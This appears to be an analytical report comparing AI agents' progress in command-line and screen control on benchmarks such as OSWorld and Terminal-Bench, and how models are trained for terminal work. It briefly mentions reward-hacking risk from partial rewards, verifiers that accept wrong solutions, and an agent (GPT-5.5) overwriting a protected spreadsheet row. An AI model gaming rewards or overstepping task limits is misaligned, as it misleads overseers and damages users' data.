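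METR considers its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain, because it had to assume the value of β and had little other data on similar work. On the software side, *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025. The tasks also cover software and research in general, so they measure command-line work only approximately.

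METR's current overview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still reports similar exponential trends across domains, at different absolute levels. Newer OSWorld scores allow a rough update. If every OSWorld task had the median length of 112 seconds, or 2.6 minutes after METR's correction for failures, Opus 4.8's score of 83.4% would put its horizon at about 17 minutes, 2.7 doublings above 2.6 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task length is 96 minutes, a pass rate of 20.6% gives a similar horizon of about 20 minutes, 2.2 doublings below the median.

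METR found a 100-minute horizon for software in March 2025, and a fiftieth of that is two minutes. Growth from two minutes to between 17 and 20 minutes by late May 2026 implies a doubling every four and a half months or slightly less, well within METR's range for software and reasoning. If β was also 0.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, winter progress there of 0.28 in log-odds a month would correspond to a doubling about every two months, which is at the fast end of that range.

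Both estimates for Opus 4.8 may be too high, even though they agree. On OSWorld 2.0, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. The formula, applied to Opus 4.7's overall pass rate, would predict 30% to 40% on a half-hour task. Neither model passed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Success may depend on more than task length, or on length in a different way than the formula assumes.

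In mid-2026, agents could still complete longer tasks on the command line than through screen control. Opus 4.8 passed 78.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which puts its horizon at about 4.6 times the length of a typical task. If a typical task took an expert only half an hour, the horizon would be 2.3 hours, seven or eight times as long as for screen control. The actual tasks are probably longer, averaging roughly 200 minutes, though a few very long ones may have raised that average. Terminal-Bench's human times are estimates for experts, while OSWorld's were measured on students learning the software, who would be slower. Using expert times for OSWorld would make the gap even larger.

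### How much of OSWorld needs the screen?

Epoch AI examined every OSWorld task and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In one, the agent has to close a frozen word processor from the command line. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or Python scripts. One such task is to fill the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The agent has to find out which file is open, but a short script can do the rest. The verifier checks only the result, so the agent can pass either way.

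The percentages are approximate because one researcher classified all the tasks and another checked only a random sample. Agents do use code to complete these tasks, however. On the official leaderboard, agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the screen. In one attempt without such a tool, Claude Sonnet 4 installed packages for editing spreadsheets with code.

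The official OSWorld 2.0 runs mostly gave agents only screen and keyboard actions, but an agent can still use these to open a terminal window and type into it. This helps explain how GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. Opus 4.7 divided its effort more evenly, with about 37% on such methods and 37% on the graphical interface. Across the models that *OSWorld 2.0* analyses, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions and clicks made up 27.4%. Some newer harnesses, such as the one in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), give the agent a separate tool for running shell commands on the same machine.

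The OSWorld score can therefore rise without better screen control. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the best listed score rose from 62.9% to 85.0%. Suppose the top agents in both months passed 80% of the screen-dependent tasks, which make up 55% of the benchmark. If the pass rate on the other 45% rose from 42% to 91%, the overall scores would be the same as those listed. This is an extreme case, but the overall scores cannot rule it out.

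Terminal work alone cannot explain the rise from 12.2% in 2024 to Fable 5's 85.0%. A terminal could help with 45% of the tasks. If agents had gone from passing none of these to passing all of them, that would account for 45 points of the 73-point rise, leaving at least 28 points for tasks that depend on the screen. Even if Fable 5 passed every task that a terminal could help with, it must have passed at least 73% of the rest to reach 85.0%.

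Better command-line skill raises scores on both OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, whereas better clicking does little for Terminal-Bench scores. If command-line skill has improved faster, OSWorld scores overstate progress in screen control, and the true difference between the rates is larger than the measured one. Scores on only the OSWorld tasks that require screen control would allow a much better comparison.

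### Which was ahead, and which was faster?

The table shows how capable agents were, judged by the length and kind of task they could handle, separately from how fast their scores rose.

| Period | Higher level | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to July 2025 | Command line | Screen control, probably |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | Command line | Command line, by a factor of 1.1 to 2 |
| June to September 2026 | Command line | Command line, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 after adjustment |
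| Since October 2026 | Command line, probably | Unknown |

The first conclusion about rates depends heavily on AgentBench, since no other command-line test has scores spanning those years. METR's finding of similar growth suggests that the true difference was smaller than the eightfold difference in the scores. Screen control's low starting point also gave developers more easy improvements to make. Early agents tested on OSWorld often misjudged where to click, a basic fault that command-line agents didn't have.

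For the winter and spring of 2025–26, the upper figure comes from comparing the records up to April, and the lower one from extending the period to June and correcting GPT-5.5's score. The overlap between the tests is a reason to favour the upper half of the range, but better harnesses account for part of the rise in the best Terminal-Bench scores, which is a reason to favour the lower half.

The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, because the same models were run on both tests and all four comparisons point in the same direction. The comparisons are not independent, however, because two share the same older model and all four use Terminal-Bench 4.0. An error in the adjustment for that benchmark's sharpness would therefore affect all four.

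The best Terminal-Bench score has continued to rise since October, but Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 results for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Google reported 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the offline subset, below GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%. This single result, which Google obtained with its own harness, is not enough to show that progress in screen control has slowed.

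## How are models trained for command-line work?

Developers train models for command-line work mainly by having them imitate recorded sessions and practise on tasks that a program can check. In studies published in 2026, these methods raised the scores of small open models by up to 30 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Models that were already strong usually gained much less. The leading laboratories have disclosed little about how they train their models.

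### Imitating recorded sessions

In supervised fine-tuning, a capable model, called the teacher, attempts many tasks in containers while software records what it types and what the terminal returns. Another model, the student, then learns to predict the teacher's actions. At each step, the training software shows the student the session so far and calculates how likely the student was to produce the teacher's next action. It then adjusts the student slightly to make that action more likely. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, write the quantity that training reduces in this form:

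loss = −Σ ln p(action | session so far)

The loss is summed over every action in every recorded session. The teacher's command adds 1.61 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 20%, and 0.69 if the probability is 50%. The student receives the instructions and the terminal's output as input but isn't trained to predict them.

Fine-tuning doesn't require a verifier, although developers can use one to discard sessions in which the teacher failed.

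### NVIDIA's half a million sessions

Pi and colleagues at NVIDIA trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model that scored 38.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, as the teacher model. The training required far more tasks than people could write by hand.

Nearly half of the sessions used existing problems in mathematics, programming and bug fixing. Each problem was put into the Terminus 2 prompt with an added instruction about where to save the answer, such as `/app/solution.txt`. These tasks had no tests.

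DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the other tasks. For some, it turned a scientific or algorithmic problem into a terminal task with input files and tests. For the rest, it received a list of basic skills in one of nine fields, such as security or data processing, and had to combine three to five of them in a new task that was hard to solve but easy to check.

The researchers built only nine containers, one for each field, which avoided the slow work of building and repairing a container for every task. They also used no reference solutions, so they could not directly check that a task was possible or that its tests accepted a correct answer.

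DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted the tasks in Terminus 2, which produced 490,520 sessions. To limit contamination, the researchers removed any task that shared a run of 14 words with Terminal-Bench 2.0. They also discarded sessions that revealed the teacher's identity or contained Chinese characters. The table shows the students' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Parameters | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
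|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.5% | 13.0% | 10.5 |
| 14 billion | 4.0% | 20.2% | 16.2 |
| 32 billion | 3.4% | 27.4% | 24.0 |

Before training, the largest model did no better than the mid-sized one, but afterwards it scored 7 points higher. Larger models seem to learn more from the same sessions. None of the three matched the teacher model.

The gains were uneven across subjects. The largest model's score on the 24 software engineering tasks rose from 5.0% to 31.7%. But all three models still failed every attempt at the four mathematics tasks, even though a third of the training sessions came from mathematics problems.

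### Which choices mattered?

Pi and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data to find out what each contributed. Most of the scores below have margins of error of about 2 points.

| Training data | Sessions | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 162,692 | 5.4% |
| Programming problems | 31,960 | 6.3% |
| Bug fixing | 31,661 | 7.0% |
| All reused problems | 226,313 | 9.7% |
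| Tasks adapted from other problems | 124,366 | 6.2% |
| Tasks invented from skills | 139,841 | 12.4% |
| All tasks by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Everything | 490,520 | 13.0% |

The tasks invented from skills produced nearly the whole gain on their own. Adding the other 350,000 sessions raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Filtering had a larger effect and, surprisingly, lowered the student's score. On the tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, the student scored 12.4% when it learned from every session, 6.7% when it learned only from sessions the teacher had finished, and 5.1% when it learned only from sessions that passed the tests. Pi and colleagues suggest that strict filtering removed too much data, and that the student learns from failed sessions how errors arise and how to recover from them.

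The amount of data doesn't fully explain the drop, because the student did no worse when it trained on the skill-based half alone. Filtering also changes which tasks remain. Fewer than a third of the sessions passed, and those probably came from the easier tasks, so the student would have seen fewer difficult tasks.

Li and colleagues found the opposite with a stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B. In their tasks, the agent has to write a program that reproduces the output of existing scientific software, and the verifier tests the program on inputs the agent has not seen. The student scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before training, 53.6% after training on successful sessions and 46.8% after training on the same amount of text from failed ones. NVIDIA, however, compared successes with a mixture rather than with failures alone. The quality of the tests may also matter. In a blind review, people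 agreed with 98% of the verdicts from Li and colleagues' verifier, whereas NVIDIA had no reference solutions for its tests.

NVIDIA's other changes to training made little difference. The student scored 10.4% when it trained on the reused problems first and the newer tasks afterwards, compared with 13.0% when it trained on a mix of both. Doubling the maximum length of the sessions it could learn from gave scores between 10.3% and 11.9%.

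### Better sessions instead of more

NVIDIA's training data no longer helps a stronger model. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on a sample of it, the model's score went from 47.9% to 47.2%. Qwen3.8-27B was already better than the model that generated the data. Three other public datasets raised its score by at most 1.5 points.

Later datasets have produced better results with far fewer sessions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares its dataset, TerminalHorizon, with several others, including CLI-Universe, RST and Terminal-Universe. The table shows the results for two starting models, all obtained in Terminus 2.

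| Starting model | Training data | Sessions | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (3.4%) | NVIDIA's | 490,500 | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (3.4%) | CLI-Universe | 6,000 | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (41.6%) | RST | 327,200 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (41.6%) | Terminal-Universe | 32,000 | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (41.6%) | TerminalHorizon | 2,852 | 55.8% |

Zou and colleagues credit the length of their sessions, which average 53 exchanges with the terminal, compared with 4 to 16 in the other datasets they measured. To build these sessions, they had one agent write a task and another attempt it. If the second agent could skip work because the supplied files already did it, they rebuilt the task. They then extended each task with requirements that depended on earlier results.

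The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the groups also used different teachers, and newer teachers are better. Each group's data also tends to rank first in that group's comparison, perhaps because the researchers chose settings that suited it.

### Practising with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's. The software starts several copies of a task's container, and the model attempts the task in each. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common method then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

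advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the actions in the passing attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times.

If every attempt at a task passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Tasks therefore have to suit the model's current ability. In *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the model made a group of 32 attempts at each task. Every attempt failed in about 40% of the groups, and the software discarded those groups.

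*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this waste by rewarding the model for the share of tests it passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them. The share of tasks on which attempts received different rewards rose from 49% to 86%. With partial rewards, a model might collect credit for easy tests without finishing the task, and the bonus is meant to discourage that.

In one example, the task was to install and configure a web server. Before training, the model passed one of eight tests, and letting it reason at length used eleven times as many tokens without improving the result. After training, it passed all eight. It used the error messages to find and correct two problems. The container lacked `sudo`, the usual command for gaining administrator rights, and the configuration file had the wrong structure.

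### Environments that models write

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of containers with reliable tests, so researchers have models write them. Shen and colleagues began with sources such as Stack Overflow. One Stack Overflow question asked how to convert text to a date in Java. A model turned it into a task in which the agent must repair a program that crashes on dates and counts events under the wrong month.

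Each task's tests had to fail in an untouched container and pass after the reference solution had run, much as in TerminalWorld. These checks don't catch tests for requirements missing from the instructions, because the same model wrote the solution and the tests. Another model therefore reviewed tasks that no agent had solved and rejected 94 as faulty. The researchers also had a model make easy tasks harder and hard tasks easier, which brought the total to 4,567 environments. They had the resources to train the smaller of their two models on only 560 of these.

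Ivison and colleagues generated 14,601 environments and used GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect them. It flagged 76% for verifiers that could accept an incorrect solution and 11% for giving away the answer. After repairs and removals, 13,565 remained. The repairs raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of easier tasks, from 59.8% to 65.6%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, which is within the margin of error.

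The table adds a third study, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, which used a plain pass-or-fail reward.

| Study | Environments | Model | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3,255 | Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | 2.0 | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | 4,567 | Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 3.1% | 10.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | 4,567 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0 | 40.0% | 43.0% |
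| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 | Qwen 3.5 2B | 2.1 | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 | Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.1 | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 | Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 | Qwen 3.6 27B | 2.1 | 43.6% | 43.9% |

The two models that started above 40% gained 3.0 and 0.3 points, and both gains could be due to chance. Every weaker model improved by more than its margin of error.

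The number of environments seems to matter less than one might expect. Ivison and colleagues used the same method to train the 9-billion-parameter model on each of thirteen datasets. Their own dataset gave the best result, but Gandhi and colleagues' much smaller one reached 28.4%, and a dataset of ordinary bug fixes reached 27.3%. Training on one of the datasets lowered the score to 15.9%.

A stronger teacher isn't essential either. Training the 9-billion-parameter model on 3,100 environments it wrote itself raised its score to 27.3%. Ivison and colleagues suggest that a task can be easier to create than to solve, as with a sudoku puzzle.

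### Harbor as a training tool

A benchmark task and a training task need the same parts. In Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, Alex Shaw, one of the benchmark's creators, says the team wanted a format general enough for almost any job on a computer. When an agent attempts a task in this format, Harbor produces a recording of the session and a verdict. Developers can fine-tune a model on the recordings or use the verdicts as rewards for reinforcement learning.

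Merrill and Shaw built Harbor for both testing and improving agents because agent developers had asked how they could do both. Pi and colleagues used Harbor to produce their sessions and extended it to run on research computing clusters. Shen and colleagues' environments are in Harbor's format, and Gandhi and colleagues converted about 2,500 of their environments to that format.

Training requires far more containers than testing. Ivison and colleagues' settings imply at least 128,000 attempts in a full run of 500 steps, compared with 445 for a standard evaluation on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They used Harbor only for evaluation and wrote their own container software for training, partly because renting cloud containers would have cost about $3,150 for one training run of the 9-billion-parameter model.

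### Do the gains transfer to other tests?

Shared formats make it easy to train on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, so a higher Terminal-Bench score could reflect familiarity with the format. Pi and colleagues tested their models only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same harness that produced the training sessions.

Gandhi and colleagues found that most of the improvement from training could fail to carry over to another benchmark. Their training raised the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from their own generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or about one more task out of 89.

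Ivison and colleagues had better results with a 9-billion-parameter model. It gained 16 points on Terminal-Bench Lite in the harness used for training and 8 to 14 points in three others, so at least half of the gain did not depend on the harness. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. With access to a terminal, its score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it had learned to use the terminal for geometry.

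Other experiments also found gains outside the training tasks:

| Study | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Building real software (15 tasks) | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | Translating C programs into Rust (100 tasks) | 15.0% | 24.0% |
| Zou and colleagues | Automating business processes | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| Zou and colleagues | Airline customer service | 79.0% | 84.5% |
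| Li and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Shen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, and their first result is a gain of five tasks. The business and customer service tests are the strongest evidence of transfer because they are the least like the training tasks. The last row shows that these methods remain far from the best models. Qwen3.8-27B could solve about half of Terminal-Bench 2.0, but after training it solved only two more of the 66 tasks in version 4.0. None of these studies tested whether terminal training improves screen control.

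### What the leading laboratories have not disclosed

Pi and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the training data behind the leading terminal agents was largely undisclosed. The laboratories have not said which terminal tasks they train on, how many they use, how closely those tasks resemble Terminal-Bench, or how they divide training between imitation and reinforcement learning. Merrill and Shaw say several laboratories called the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 among the best environments they had seen. This suggests that the laboratories collect such environments, but not that they trained on these tasks.

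Public data probably can't explain the record scores on the leaderboard. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that open environments often have faulty tests or broken containers and are too easy to teach frontier models much. That fits the small gains of the stronger models above. If the laboratories rely on the same methods, they must have harder tasks and better verifiers than researchers have published. Without scores for a leading model before and after terminal training, outsiders can't tell how much of its progress came from that training rather than from a better general model.

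## Why would control through text advance faster?

Command-line scores have risen faster since late 2025, most likely because practice during training takes fewer resources in a terminal, but no experiment has tested this directly. Experiments give more support to another explanation, that one command can replace many clicks, though this mainly explains why text agents were ahead, not why they improved faster. Difficulty finding items on a screen mattered a lot in 2024 but matters much less now.

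A constant advantage can keep one kind of control ahead without making it improve faster. An explanation also has to account for the timing, because screen-control scores probably rose faster until summer 2025, and command-line scores have risen faster since then.

### Learning from text and code

Before language models are trained as agents, they learn from large amounts of text. That text includes manuals, scripts and forum answers full of shell commands, but few records of people moving a mouse. In Snorkel AI's interview with the Terminal-Bench team, Mike Merrill says models reasoned poorly about images but had been good at writing code for years.

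If familiarity is the cause, models should do much worse with commands they have never seen. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. It gave screen agents and command agents the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same instructions, starting files and verifiers. Screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Command agents could make changes only through commands that a recent project, CLI-Anything, had created for each program, and could not write their own scripts.

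| Model | Screen | Commands | Repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The three models that used both text commands and the screen did about twice as well on the screen, so text control is not automatically better. Unfamiliarity with the commands was a smaller problem than their many missing or faulty functions, which meant they could satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' checks. GPT-5.5 then extended the commands to cover every check, and its pass rate rose to 69.3% even though they were still new to it. That figure is an upper limit because the repairs relied on the verifiers. GPT-5.5 also has no screen score for comparison.

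Strong models can also learn a new tool from a short guide. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an unfamiliar set of tools for controlling a desktop. The tools rejected 17.4% of its calls because the inputs were badly formed. With a written guide, the share fell to 1.4%, but the model's score on OSWorld rose by only 1.6 points.

A model that knows shell commands may not use them. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) reports that on 160 tasks that allowed both clicks and commands, the small model Qwen3.5-9B never issued a command, while GPT-5.5 used only commands. Early training on text probably gave command-line agents their lead, but models had that advantage all along, so it can't explain why a different kind of control began improving faster in 2025.

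### Finding the right button

A command's output contains the exact file name or error, whereas an agent looking at a screenshot has to find the item and work out its position. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill on its own, using 1,581 items that experienced users labeled in full-screen images, mostly of professional software. A model receives an image and an instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and must give a point inside the right item. The average item covers 0.07% of the image, about the size of a square 38 pixels wide on a 1920 × 1080 screen.

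The best model scored 18.9% in early 2025. A method that predicted the likely region and then zoomed in raised that to 48.1%. By October, the small model in *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) scored 52.8%. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7%.

Locating items no longer seems to be the main obstacle in whole screen tasks. Astra made 68% fewer errors than Sol on ScreenSpot-Pro, but the credit it missed on OSWorld 2.0 was only a fifth lower, at 27.4 points compared with 34.3. If a task needed ten clicks, each as hard as an item in ScreenSpot-Pro, and one miss ruined it, the pass rate would be 0.769¹⁰, or 7%, for Sol and 0.927¹⁰, or 47%, for Astra. In real tasks, most buttons are easier to find than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and an agent that misses can usually see the mistake and try again.

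*OSWorld 2.0* also attributes most failures to causes other than vision and timing, such as forgotten requirements, missed messages and skipped checks. Vision and timing still cause some failures. In one booking task, a pop-up window keeps moving, so the agent clicks where the close button was when it received the screenshot. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that changes this way. But only 11% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were easy for agents, and the paper attributes this largely to such visual and timing demands.

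Text descriptions of the screen help agents much less than they used to. In the original 2024 OSWorld tests, the best score was about twice as high with a text list of on-screen items as with screenshots alone. In 2026, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 code tools, screenshots and text descriptions, then removed them one at a time. It scored 65.6% with everything, 62.8% without the descriptions and 66.1% without the screen tools. In log-odds, the advantage of text descriptions fell from 0.81 to 0.12, though the 2026 agent could also use code to find out what was on the screen.

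Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed screen attempts and found that 39% failed mainly because the agent couldn't find the right menu or control. In the other 61%, the agent did steps in the wrong order, left some out or stopped too soon. They then added step-by-step directions, including menu paths, to 176 tasks. GPT-5.4 worked 21% faster but passed only one more task. The model seems to have had more trouble carrying out a long sequence of actions than knowing the sequence.

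### One command or 800 actions

Suppose an agent has to rename 200 photos, changing `IMG_0001.jpg` to `paris_0001.jpg` and so on. One line in the terminal does it:

```
for f in IMG_*.jpg; do mv -n "$f" "paris_${f#IMG_}"; done
```

The loop renames each file whose name starts with `IMG_`, changing that prefix to `paris_`. The `-n` option prevents it from overwriting an existing file. Listing the files beforehand and counting them afterwards take one command each, so the whole job takes three actions.

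To rename 200 files on screen, the agent could click each file, press F2, type the new name and press Enter, which takes 800 actions plus scrolling. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, the chance of getting every name right is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 45%. If the agent makes mistakes ten times as often when it writes commands but needs only three of them, it still succeeds 97% of the time. The official OSWorld 2.0 set-up also pauses for three seconds after each action, which would add 40 minutes of waiting over 800 actions.

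However, Ubuntu's file manager can rename many files at once. The agent can select them all, press F2, choose the find-and-replace option, fill in two boxes and confirm, which takes about seven actions. The advantage of the command line therefore depends on whether the graphical program has a bulk feature and the agent knows about it. A mistake in a command can also do more damage, since one wrong pattern can misname all 200 files.

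Each kind of control suits some tasks better. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks was to draw a diagram with four pages and twelve labelled shapes. Every command agent passed, while the screen agents ran out of steps before finishing. Another task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. Every screen agent passed and every command agent failed, because the program's menus supported the task better than its commands did.

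Text control takes fewer actions per task, which makes it more reliable but doesn't necessarily make it improve faster. If the error rate per action halves from 1% to 0.5%, the success rate on a 100-click task rises from 37% to 61%, a gain of 0.98 in log-odds. On a three-command task, it rises from 97.0% to 98.5%, a gain of 0.70. Greater reliability per action should therefore help screen agents at least as much.

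### What happens when screen agents can write code?

If long sequences of clicks hold screen agents back, access to code should raise their scores and shorten their runs. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system in which a planning model divides each job between a programmer agent, which writes scripts, and an operator agent, which uses the screen. The table shows its results on OSWorld.

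| Method | Pass rate | Steps per passed task |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Screen only | 50.7% | 11.2 |
| Both | 60.8% | 10.2 |

Letting CoAct-1 write code as well as control the screen raised its pass rate by 10 points. The gain was largest in office programs (43.5% to 64.8%), where a script can replace repetitive editing. Tasks that took more steps also failed more often, though they were probably harder in other ways. But planning may have mattered more than code. The model that operated the screen scored 31.4% by itself, 19 points less than the screen-only version of CoAct-1, which seems to have kept the planner.

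More recent results show smaller gains. Shi and colleagues ran six models on the same 244 OSWorld tasks with and without commands. Step counts are averages over all attempts, including failures.

| Model | Screen only | With commands | Extra tasks passed | Steps, screen only | Steps, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 3 | 14.7 | 19.0 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 8 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
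| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 2 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | 7 | 34.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 7 | 58.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on both | 23.4% | 40.2% | 41 | 39.6 | 28.6 |

Commands increased the average number of steps for three of the six models. Shi and colleagues report that every model saved steps on tasks it passed both with and without commands, with ratios of 1.10 to 2.63. However, they averaged the ratios for individual tasks, which exaggerates the saving. If commands halve the steps on one task and double them on another, the average ratio is 1.25, even though there is no consistent saving.

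The gains may be small because most OSWorld tasks are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task needs only six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, so a script can save few steps. Shi and colleagues also left out tasks that use several programs, where code raised CoAct-1's score by 12 points.

Code seems to help more on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The StateAct system works with a program's data directly where it can and leaves visual work to a separate screen agent. According to figures Wang and colleagues collected, StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 passed 26.9% of the tasks at about $8 per task, while the same model in the benchmark's standard set-up passed 20.6% at about $72 per task. Wang and colleagues' own system raised Claude Opus 5's pass rate from 31.4% to 35.2% and cut the cost by a fifth. The increase in pass rate amounts to four tasks, so it could be chance.

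Agents that mix the two methods can switch several times within a job. In one example from *HybridCUA* (2026), an agent opens a menu in a word processor, then runs a Python script to set an essay's font size and line spacing. It later closes the menu and checks the saved file with code. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where 40.7% of its actions were commands. On OSWorld 2.0, 55.1% were.

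Using more code doesn't always help. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 relied mostly on code and passed 13.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, which relied on code less, passed 18.2%. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval message.

### Is practice cheaper in a terminal?

A screen task usually needs a virtual desktop with working applications, not just a container, and the agent has to process a stream of screenshots. Shi and colleagues say that screen environments are expensive to build and often need manual work for each program, whereas command-line environments are easier to automate. Their system used AI agents to prepare 16 desktop programs and another model to judge success. By comparison, researchers had already generated more than 13,000 terminal environments with tests.

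If practice drives progress, a model should improve most with the kind of control it practises, even when its early training stays the same. The last two rows of the table above fit this prediction. Access to commands helped Qwen3.5-9B pass seven more tasks before it was trained on 4,923 successful sessions, and 41 more afterwards. Its screen-only score rose by less than 2 points after the training. However, the sessions deliberately used commands wherever they were efficient, so this wasn't an equal test of clicking and typing.

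Screen tasks can take a long time, which matters when training needs many thousands of attempts. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra about 40. On Zhou and colleagues' matched tasks, which were much shorter, GPT-5.4 averaged 456 seconds on the screen and 254 with commands. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 245 seconds on the screen and 209 with commands.

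The difference in cost may be shrinking too. The next table compares the cost per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the change in the cost ratio matters more than its exact value.

| Model | Released in 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | $72 | $20 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | $14 | $8 | 1.8 |
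| Claude Opus 5 | July | $28 | $18 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10 | $10 | 1.0 |

Astra's OSWorld 2.0 cost comes from a harness with code tools, which may have lowered it. These figures also leave out the work of building tasks, where the difference may be larger. If the command line is ahead because practice there costs less, screen control should start to catch up as its environments become cheaper to build and run.

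### Did companies put coding first?

AI companies may simply have spent more on coding agents, which work mainly through text. If so, which kind of control improves faster should change when the companies' priorities change, even if the technology doesn't.

The timing fits this explanation. In November 2025, Merrill recalled that a year earlier, most people who wanted models to control computers were interested in clicking through graphical screens. Screen-control scores were rising faster than command-line scores at that time. Claude Code, Codex CLI and similar products appeared in 2025, and command-line scores pulled ahead that winter. But Merrill helped create a command-line benchmark, which may have biased his recollection, and he was describing general interest, not what companies spent.

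GPT-6 Astra is a partial counterexample. In its announcement, OpenAI calls it "the world's best computer use model" and discusses screen control before coding. Astra was much faster than its predecessor on screen tasks, but its score rose more on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on OSWorld 2.0. A launch announcement may reflect marketing more than research priorities, and companies haven't disclosed how they divide their training budgets.

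### Do the tests create the gap?

The difference in pace could also come from the kinds of work tested. Terminal-Bench instructions have to name every file that the verifier will check, whereas 40% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks depend on information missing from the instructions and 36% involve conflicting or outdated information. Those tasks would be difficult through text too. Results from ShellBench, which also involves contradictory files, support this. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench but not on ShellBench.

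The original OSWorld is also an unreliable measure of progress. Epoch AI found that the benchmark's maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since the major repair of July 2025, and that another 10% or so of the tasks depended on live websites. Changes to the instructions or websites could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

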